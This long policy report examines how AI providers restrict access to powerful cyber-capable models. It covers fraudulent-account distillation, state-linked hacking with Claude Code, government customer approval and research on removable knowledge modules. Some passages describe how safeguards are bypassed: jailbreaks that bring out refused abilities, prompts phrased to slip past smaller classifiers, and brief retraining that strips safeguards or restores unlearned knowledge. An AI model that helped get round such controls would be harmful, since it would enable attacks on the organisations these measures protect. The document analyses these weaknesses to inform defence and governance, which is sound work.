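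With a restricted AI model, the roles are reversed. The provider has the dangerous material, such as a working exploit, and the customer might pass it on. Lampson's remedies don't transfer well here. He required a confined program to keep nothing in memory between calls, but a security tester has to keep the exploit in order to use it. He also required that if a confined program calls an untrusted one, that program must be confined too. The nearest equivalent is a contract that binds the customer's subcontractors, but they could break it, whereas an operating system can enforce Lampson's rule.

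Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the amount. A provider can do this by capping how many answers each account receives, which hinders someone who needs millions of answers but doesn't hinder someone who needs only one exploit.

### Resale through thousands of accounts

The largest documented case involved people who needed millions of answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic prohibits others from distilling Claude and did not offer commercial access in China.

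| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and technical data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Technical data, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

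The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. The companies got access through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic made the attribution itself, and the accused companies are its competitors, although it says other firms had seen the same actors in some cases. The accounts were fraudulent from the start, so the case is evidence of weak checks at sign-up and does not show how often properly vetted customers pass on their access. Special schemes are also vulnerable. Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and startups as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened verification for all three.

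Some of Anthropic's evidence came from payment methods, timing and network addresses. A provider can compare these without reading anyone's conversations, so access control alone could probably expose a large resale network. Anthropic also relied on the content of requests, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same ability. A customer who asks for one exploit and gives it to a friend leaves neither kind of pattern.

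Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Banning the accounts could stop further copying, but MiniMax still had the answers it had collected.

### State-linked groups with ordinary accounts

Government-backed groups have also misused models without joining a restricted programme. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases, and Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so some accounts probably stayed active for days after it detected the attack.

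Such delays matter more as AI carries out more of each attack. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly use AI to run large parts of their attacks, often with people only supervising.

People have also used AI models for surveillance and propaganda. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a religious affairs intelligence office in China that replaced many teams of analysts and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that OpenAI banned accounts behind an operation it traced to Russia, but did not identify who ultimately ran the operation. The operation had set up a research organization in Latin America, whose local employees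 apparently worked in good faith, unaware of the Russian connection. If such an organization applied for a trusted access programme, its staff could show genuine passports and describe their work honestly.

Providers can count only the misuse they find. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm also warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

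There is some evidence that restricting the strongest models helped. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covers the misuse that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, none of it involved Fable or Mythos-class models. But those models were available for only part of that period, Fable also had strong guardrails, and a careful customer who passed on exploits might have escaped notice.

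Outsiders may also have gained access to a restricted model through one of Anthropic's partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that a handful of users in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. One member was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, but this statement did not confirm the access. Vetting customers would not catch this kind of access, because a provider's vendors are not its customers.

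### What the countermeasures can stop

Providers have several ways to keep access with the people they approved, and each leaves a gap.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound key, which a chip uses to sign requests without ever revealing it | Copying a key from a file | An approved user who lends out the device, or a hacker who controls it |
| Short-lived credential, valid for perhaps an hour | Using or selling an old key | Misuse within the hour, or an intruder who can keep obtaining new credentials |
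| Usage monitoring | Resale and bulk copying | A few requests that resemble the customer's normal work |
| Contract liability | Careless sharing by firms with money and a reputation to lose | Front companies, and customers whose courts will not enforce the contract |
| Data retention | Hiding misuse from investigators | The misuse itself, because investigators read the records afterwards |

Suppose a thief copies a bank's access key on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday. With an ordinary key, the thief would have access all weekend. A credential that expires after an hour would limit that access to an hour at most, and a key locked inside a chip could not be copied. Neither measure would stop a dishonest employee from accepting strangers' requests and entering them on her own approved computer.

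Monitoring might catch the employee, but only after she has started. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators usually detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and then ban the account. An automatic system can act sooner, but it will also interrupt more honest customers.

Data retention has a commercial cost, because many businesses do not want a supplier to keep their confidential work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi) mentions Fable's data retention issues among the difficulties Anthropic faced in a quarter of slower growth. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, which should suit customers who worry about secrecy. But if a provider keeps no conversations, investigators cannot reread them when a customer's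 exploit turns up in an attack months later.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Even when each person is very unlikely to leak access, a large programme will probably have a leak. Suppose each credential holder has an independent 0.1% chance per year of losing, sharing or selling access. The chance that all *n* holders keep it safe for *t* years is 0.999ⁿᵗ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿᵗ.

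| Credential holders | Chance of a leak in 3 months | In 6 months | In a year | Average leaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 39% | 63% | 1 |
| 15,000 | 98% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 15 |

The last row is the programme of 300 organizations with 50 users each, or 15,000 holders. Its yearly chance of a leak would stay at 10% only if each holder's chance were about 1 in 142,000. In a programme with 100 holders, each holder's chance could be about 1 in 950 for the same overall risk.

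The 0.1% is an assumption, and leaks are not really independent, since a single breach at a security vendor could expose hundreds of customers' keys at once. For the same average number of leaked keys, this clustering makes a year without leaks more likely but bad years much worse.

A leaked key is also less serious if the provider notices quickly. If 15,000 holders leak 15 keys a year and the provider takes 30 days to notice each leak, outsiders would get 450 days of access a year, or more than one unauthorized user at any time on average. Noticing within a day would cut that to 15 days. For a large programme, faster detection may be easier to achieve than near-perfect behaviour by thousands of people, but an attacker who needs only one exploit could still get it in a day.

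### How long does control have to hold?

Controlling a model protects people only until attackers can get the same abilities from a rival's public model or an open-weight model they run themselves, so a provider does not have to control it forever.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary widely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. Both estimates predate the restricted cyber models of 2026, and the lag in finding software flaws may differ from the overall average.

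The well-known case of DeepSeek R1, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), fits the shorter estimate. DeepSeek released this open-weight model in January 2025 and claimed it could rival leading closed models. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, only four months earlier. Distillation can shorten the lag further, so leaked answers may reduce how long access control is useful.

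A hosted model's guardrails, like its customer vetting, can limit attackers only until an equally capable open-weight model is available. Attackers can then use that model instead and remove its safeguards. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

The case for restricting access anyway is that it gives defenders a few months to repair flaws before attackers can find them. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* repeats Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between April and late May 2026. It also reports that Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. This is good evidence that restricting access briefly can be useful.

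However, developers still have to repair the flaws after they are found. To repair 10,000 in three months, they would have to fix about 770 a week, and hospitals and water companies would then have to install the updates. Some old equipment never receives updates. The argument is also much weaker for biology, because software developers can sometimes send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can develop a vaccine and give it to everyone that quickly.

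Gomes argues that restricting access can weaken safety overall because people who cannot use a model legally may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models on their own computers, where nobody monitors their use. As evidence, he cites the $160 million chip-smuggling case and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said they suspected or had proof that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

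Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that the restrictions increased total harm. The survey covers employers' bans, and an office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot is not comparable to an attacker looking for exploits. Gomes writes mainly about limits on open-weight models. His warning applies to restriction "without governed alternatives", and he expects monitored cloud services with subsidized access to keep more people under oversight. A provider that sells a guarded public version alongside its restricted one already offers part of that alternative.

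The disagreement depends largely on how soon an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere. Until then, attackers who lose access have to use a weaker one, so restriction reduces what they can do. Once they can download an equivalent, restriction mostly inconveniences honest customers and pushes some of them towards models that nobody monitors. A provider therefore has good reason to set a date for reviewing each restriction, and to relax it when comparable models become public.

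The lag also affects how many defenders should get access. Under the assumptions above, expanding a programme from 100 credential holders to 1,000 raises the chance of a leak within three months from 2.5% to 22%. The extra risk is easier to justify for people who maintain widely used software than for people who only use it. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits without needing access to the model.

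## Who decides when customers and governments conflict?

A provider's customers can clash over data, when competitors use the same service and must not see each other's secrets, or over access, when one party wants another shut out. Engineers have had a good design for protecting competitors' data since 1989. Disputes over access are harder to settle because somebody has to choose between the parties, and in 2026 the US government began making that choice.

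### Keeping rivals' data apart

David Brewer and Michael Nash published their design in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), named after the barriers that financial firms keep between staff who advise competing clients. It sorts files by the company they concern, and puts companies that compete with each other into the same conflict class. A person may read a company's files only if at least one of these conditions holds:

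- The person has already read files about that company.
- The person has read nothing about any other company in its conflict class.

Suppose a security consultancy works for Northbank, Southbank and an oil company. The two banks compete, so they share a conflict class, and the oil company is in a separate one. Which files Ana, an analyst, may open depends on what she has already read.

| Ana has read | Northbank's files | Southbank's files | Oil company's files |
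|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The oil company's files | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Northbank's files | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

Nobody has to assign Ana to a bank in advance. Her own first choice closes off the other one.

Under this rule, secrets can still leak through a third company. If Ana copies Northbank's secrets into the oil company's folder, a colleague who works for Southbank and the oil company can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing too. Ana may write to a company's files only if she cannot read confidential files about any other company. Once she has read both Northbank's and the oil company's files, she can write to neither, which is very inconvenient if her job is writing reports. The restriction does not apply to information that the firm has disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns.

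The consultancy needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, here two. AI may make this minimum harder to keep to, because one person can now review far more systems. The consultancy Booz Allen told Anthropic that a single analyst using Claude Mythos Preview had reviewed eight live systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Such work used to take a larger team several months. If the systems had belonged to eight competing banks, the firm would have needed eight analysts to keep its knowledge of each bank's weaknesses separate.

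The AI model is easier to isolate than a person. Ana will remember what she has read, but a provider can start a new session that contains nothing from Northbank.

Suppose Northbank asks the provider to deny Southbank all access to the AI model. The Brewer-Nash rule does not apply, because both banks can use the model without seeing each other's files. If the provider decides to exclude Southbank, it can delete one entry from its access matrix, and Southbank's next request will fail. The provider could exclude Northbank just as effectively, and nothing in the matrix is a reason to prefer either bank.

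A provider could try to avoid choosing by serving only customers that no government objects to, but the list would shrink quickly. If ten governments each rejected a random 20% of applicants, about 11% would remain (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). The provider would still have to choose if one government insisted that a hospital have access and another insisted that it be refused.

### How the US government came to approve customers

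Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first members of their restricted programmes themselves. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. RUSI points out that the threshold for including a model is classified. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone came ten days after the executive order.

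The government relaxed that order on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted" organizations, as Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports. An anonymous source said the list had more than 100 organizations, many of them in Project Glasswing. The permission covered those organizations' foreign employees, but Anthropic still needed a licence to supply anyone else.

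Every organization on the list was American. Anthropic had extended Mythos access to groups in 15 countries at the start of the month. Its partners abroad had to wait while it negotiated with the government on their behalf.

On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT‑5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI did not name the customers. It called the limited preview temporary and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

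In July, CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* notes that CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter and that a White House official denied the report. The official said the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

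An anonymous source told CNBC that the White House would approve customers through Gold Eagle, a programme it had launched that week. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* instead describes Gold Eagle as a voluntary clearinghouse in which agencies and companies check software flaws found by AI and coordinate the repairs, so the claim that it would approve customers depends on CNBC's source. The evidence that the government influenced the lists in some way is much stronger, because it had approved customers for Mythos 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol only three weeks earlier. Participation may be legally voluntary, but a company that has just lost two products to an export order has a strong reason to cooperate.

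The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organizations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra before its release. The Greek news site Enikos quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was working with the US government to reach more partners in the US and abroad.

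By December 2026 the US government's role depended on the access tier. Anthropic's October rules for its Cyber Verification Program mention the government only for the highest tier, where it helps review every application. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without new approval for models they already used, Help Net Security reports. The two lower tiers now also include Mythos models, and Anthropic does not reserve either tier for Americans. It accepts CHECK, a British government accreditation, as evidence that a testing firm is genuine.

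Anthropic has also opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the US public sector, through the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work.

No comparable rules exist for the lists the government approved in June. The White House accord six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, they set deadlines for hiring auditors and forming board committees. The White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention how customers are chosen.

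### The reasons and the objections

The government's main stated concern is that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other hostile countries could misuse the models. A senior official told Politico that the United States also wants to secure its own systems before its partners receive a model. That is a reasonable argument for a short head start, but allied countries run much of the same software, and each week of delay leaves their defenders without a tool that could find flaws in that software.

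OpenAI said that government approval should not "become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI picks customers for its own restricted models, so it was objecting to the government making that choice rather than to restriction itself.

Outside critics mostly complained about the lack of published criteria. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government chose the companies or why it left out the rest. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said there was no law, process or oversight. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as one of the most sought-after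 privileges in corporate America.

Some of the criteria may have to stay secret, since an attacker could use them to build a convincing application. But complete secrecy is a serious problem, because an excluded company cannot tell whether officials considered it a security risk, disliked its politics or never thought of it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the suspicion that politics affected the treatment of Anthropic, which was in a public fight with the administration over military use of Claude when the June order arrived.

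Others doubted that the restrictions achieved much. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, called the June approval a practical interim step. She warned that the longer American companies lacked a system for releasing models widely, the more likely China was to catch up.

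### When the provider is one of the parties

A provider may itself be in conflict with a customer. In the clearest case, the Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, asked the company to allow "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

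Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product's design or operation by any person |
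| Does Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No, because it was enforcing its contract terms in good faith | Yes, because it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. But the majority wrote that the legal definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon and its contractors stop using Claude in defence work, but it does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

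This case matters for the argument about guardrails because the court treated refusals trained into a model as manipulation of the product. Guardrails can limit what a wrongly admitted customer does, but they can also give an approved customer a reason to leave, and they don't settle who should decide what a model may do.

Providers also exclude whole groups of customers on their own initiative. Anthropic, for example, bans companies controlled by China and other restricted countries. The ban has a commercial side as well as a security one, since some of the excluded companies compete with Anthropic, and it accuses three of them of copying Claude. The mixed motives don't make the rule wrong. It is fairer than the government's June list in one respect, because a company can work out from the ownership limit whether the rule applies to it.

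The weakness of an ownership rule is that it judges people by an owner they may never have met. Anthropic justifies the rule by arguing that governments can compel companies under their control to cooperate. A European customer could make the same argument against depending on Anthropic, which had to cut off its customers abroad within hours of the US government telling it to.

### One customer under several governments

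Suppose a company in Munich that runs part of the German power grid wants to use a restricted cyber model. The following duties are invented, but each resembles a real rule or demand.

- A US export licence lets the company's engineers use the model only if they are citizens of listed countries, which include Germany but not Romania. The licence also forbids the company to give anyone else access.
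- EU data protection law lets the company send the provider only the personal data that a lawful purpose requires, with safeguards if the data leaves the EU.
- EU law on equal treatment forbids the company to treat a Romanian engineer worse than a German colleague because of nationality.
- The German government orders the company to keep the grid's weaknesses secret from foreign governments, and to let a German security agency use the model through its account.

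Duties truly collide only if no course of action satisfies both.

| Duties | Can the company obey both? | How |
|---|---|---|
| US licence and EU data protection | Probably | It confirms to the provider which engineers qualify, and sends no more data than the check needs |
| US licence and EU equal treatment | Yes, at a cost | It lets none of its engineers use the model, or negotiates a licence for the whole organization |
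| German secrecy order and Anthropic's review for the highest tier | Yes, at a cost | It does not apply for that tier |
| US licence and the German order to share access | No | One government orders what the other forbids |

A customer can avoid most of these conflicts by no longer using the model, because it can obey two prohibitions at once by doing nothing. But without the model, it may be less able to defend the grid. A conflict is unavoidable only when one government orders an action that another forbids.

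The secrecy problem could easily arise in practice. To reach the highest tier of Anthropic's programme, an organization must show that it has authority to test critical systems and describe the work it plans to do that the tier below does not allow. The US government takes part in reviewing these applications, so a foreign grid operator may have to tell American officials how it plans to test attacks on its own grid.

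The equal treatment problem is avoidable if governments approve organizations instead of individuals, as Lutnick's letter did.

The provider can do little when the US and German governments make incompatible demands. It can close the Munich company's account, which satisfies the US government, or refer the German agency's request to Washington and wait for a licence. It can use an access control system to carry out either decision, but only the two governments can remove the conflict.

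### Would better procedures help?

Publishing the criteria for access would be the easiest improvement, and Anthropic's programme is one example. A small security firm without a major accreditation can qualify for the middle tier with a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, and recent proof of work for a client. A published list lets a rejected firm see what it lacks, but an attacker can also read it and buy a company that is old enough. Anthropic therefore asks for evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

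Governments can publish rules too. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's executive order with the EU's AI Act, which states when the EU's AI Office may demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Act's provision concerns regulators' access rather than customers', but it shows that a government can explain its powers without revealing every security assessment it makes.

Appeals would correct some mistaken refusals. Anthropic lets applicants rejected from the programme reapply after seven days, but recommends this mainly for those with stronger evidence. It describes no appeal to anyone outside the company, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

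Letting people reapply is a poor substitute for an appeal. If a hostile applicant has a 1% chance of approval each time, as assumed earlier, applying every week for a year would give them a 41% chance of getting in, unless Anthropic noticed the repetition. An honest applicant who doesn't know what went wrong may submit the same application and get the same result. An appeal to a reviewer who had to give reasons would help the honest applicant more, without giving a hostile one 52 chances of approval.

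Courts are too slow for most disputes about access. The Washington court ruled nearly seven months after Hegseth's formal determination. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. A customer who sued for access to a restricted model might therefore win around the time an equivalent open model became available to download.

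Friendly governments could also vet their own organizations and accept each other's approvals. Germany's government can investigate a Munich grid operator more easily than an American company can, and the arrangement would shorten the wait for foreign partners. But it would also treat countries inside the arrangement differently from those outside it. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that gave only 10 of the EU's 27 members almost unrestricted access to advanced chips. The European Commission objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. A similar rule for AI models could let a company use a model in its Berlin office but not in its Warsaw one.

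Toh and Jain propose an independent body to set access tiers, which would take the decision away from companies with a commercial interest in it. The body could also hear appeals and publish figures on refusals. It could not release an American provider from a US export order unless the US government agreed to be bound by the body's decisions, and the events of 2026 give little reason to expect that. Even without that agreement, a common standard might be useful. RUSI argues that each company now negotiates with the government alone, and that companies with a shared standard would find it easier to resist political pressure.

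### Who is left out

Exclusion matters more when access is valuable, as access to Mythos evidently was. Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. Over a slightly longer period, Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. Repairs to widely used software also protect organizations without access, but the software they write themselves doesn't benefit unless someone with access examines it.

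Individual researchers can join only the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme, and they need a paid plan. Universities can apply as organizations, but the middle tier is for teams whose core work is offensive testing, which describes few academic groups.

Academics may also struggle to use access they have already won. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers AI models, credits or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible. In eight or nine of them, depending on how one read the terms, the public documents did not clearly show how a researcher could use an award without further action by their institution. Lavinda, a chemist, also describes winning a 25-seat workspace for her research group. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, and eighteen days after requesting a review, she had received only an automatic ticket.

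The study covers a single case at one university. Lavinda used AI models to code the documents, and the two rounds of coding agreed only weakly on whether a clear path existed. Most of the programmes offer general research access rather than access to restricted models. Still, the study identifies a kind of exclusion that would not appear in a provider's own figures, because the provider counts the researcher as approved.

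Smaller countries have the least influence over these decisions. Britain has a respected testing institute and close ties to Washington, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 for testing. A country without either has little to bargain with. RUSI expects such countries to rely more on open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

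The Stimson Center would spend more on repairing vulnerable systems and less on restricting models, though it accepts that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right. Faster repairs would help people who are not on any approved list. They would also reduce the harm of wrongly excluding someone, because a hospital with up-to-date software is less vulnerable to an attacker who gets the model first.

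## Can permissions be enforced inside a model without guardrails?

The provider has to give each approved customer certain abilities and withhold others, regardless of who chooses the customers. An operating system can easily control access to files this way because each file is separate, so the system can open one and block another regardless of what they contain.

An access matrix can only protect things that exist separately, and a model's ability to write exploits is not separate from its other abilities. Training adjusts billions of parameters together, and many of those that help the model repair a program also help it attack one. A server can therefore refuse a customer the whole model, but it cannot withhold only the model's ability to write exploits.

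A provider that wants to grant a customer one ability and withhold another therefore has two options. It can recognize when the customer is using the withheld ability and intervene, as guardrails do, or it can serve that customer a model that lacks the ability.

### The available routes

| Route | How access differs between customers | Does anything have to recognize the ability in use? | Main weakness |
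|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, each trained on filtered data | Each account uses a different model | No | A full training run for every combination of abilities |
| Trained refusals | Approved accounts use a version that refuses less | Yes, the model | The ability remains, and a jailbreak may bring it out |
| Classifiers tied to credentials | Approved accounts skip some of the classifiers | Yes, the classifier | Some harmful requests pass and some harmless ones don't |
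| Unlearning after training | Unapproved accounts use an edited copy | No | A little retraining can restore the ability |
| Modular training | The server switches parts of one model on or off | No, but somebody has to label the training data | No evidence yet from large commercial models |

The most reliable way to enforce different permissions is to train separate models for different customers. If a provider removes every text about virology from a model's training data, a jailbreak cannot extract that knowledge because the model never learned it. Wybitul considers this approach robust but impractical, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of models.

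Trained refusals cannot by themselves distinguish between customers, because all customers use the same model parameters. A provider could add a note to each conversation that the user is verified, but an attacker can write a similar note. OpenAI instead trained GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to refuse less and reserved it for vetted customers.

With classifiers, providers leave the model unchanged and vary the checks around it. Classifiers have to be fast, so providers often make them smaller than the main model. An attacker may then find a way to phrase a request that the main model can interpret but the classifier can't.

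### Training an ability into a removable part

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues present a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the team works at the technology company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the research.

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, comparing its prediction with the real word, and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. The training software calculates each adjustment from the gradient. Normally every text changes every parameter, so knowledge about viruses spreads through the whole model. GRAM applies some of the adjustments and skips others, depending on the subject of the text.

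A GRAM model has a large core that is always on. Each layer also contains one small module for every sensitive subject. When the training software reaches a batch of texts with the label "virology", it does the following:

1. It switches on the core and the virology module, and leaves the other modules off.
2. It has the model predict the texts using both parts.
3. It adjusts the virology module every time, but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the most realistic test).

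Most of what the model learns about viruses ends up in the virology module. The core always learns from general texts. In a fifth of the general batches, the software also switches on one module at random, so that the core works well with or without a module.

In the realistic test, the four modules covered virology (*V*), cybersecurity (*C*), nuclear physics (*N*) and the programming language Lisp (*L*), which stood in for specialized code. For an input *x*, the core and modules in each layer together produce

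output = core(*x*) + *v*·*V*(*x*) + *c*·*C*(*x*) + *n*·*N*(*x*) + *l*·*L*(*x*)

where *v*, *c*, *n* and *l* are each 1 or 0. Setting *v* to 0 switches off the virology module. For a university virology laboratory, the provider would set *v* to 1 and the others to 0.

Those four numbers are a row of the access matrix. The server can look them up from the customer's account without reading the request. One training run produces all 16 combinations of the four switches, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

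With GRAM, the provider decides before the conversation starts whether to switch a module on. In the design Wybitul had proposed a year earlier, the model switches on its virology expert module when a question needs it, and the system then checks the user's credentials.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Researchers usually measure a language model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because a small improvement late in training can take as much computing as a large one early on. Roland and colleagues convert loss into a compute ratio:

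compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss) ÷ (the ordinary model's full training)

The ordinary model learns from all the data and has no modules. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the fully trained ordinary model. The ideal ratio is 0 for an ability the provider has removed.

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology papers after *s* training steps is 10 × *s*^(−0.1), and it trains for 100,000 steps, ending with a loss of 3.16. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.33 on the same papers, the ordinary model reached that loss after about 60,000 steps, so the ratio is 60,000/100,000, or 0.6. In this example, switching off the module undoes 40% of the training but increases the loss by only about 5%.

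### What the experiments found

The first experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories, divided into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules and trained a tiny model of 26 million parameters. They compared GRAM with several other methods:

- **Filtering** trained five separate models, one without any of the four topics and four with one topic each.
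- **LoRA** added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each topic to a finished model that had never seen any of the four.
- **MaxEnt**, an unlearning method, took a model that had learned everything and retrained it to make its predictions on unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

They then simulated an attacker by retraining each model briefly on stories about the missing topics.

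| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Topic removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM produced almost the same results as filtering, with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt mostly hid what the model knew, since brief retraining brought back nearly all of it.

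The ratio of 0.77 for removed topics is well above 0 because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. One example begins with a boy waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien. With the module off, it still told a story, but about tiny robots working in the fields.

The second experiment was more realistic. Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Each of the four sensitive subjects added only about 40 million tokens. GRAM again closely matched filtering, and so did LoRA. All three methods resisted retraining far better than MaxEnt.

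GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same when all four modules were on, whereas LoRA's got worse when several adapters were used together. GRAM also coped better with missing labels. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM's ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those two methods treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, so the main model learns from them. With GRAM, a module that has already specialized in virology seems to absorb most of the knowledge from the unlabelled papers.

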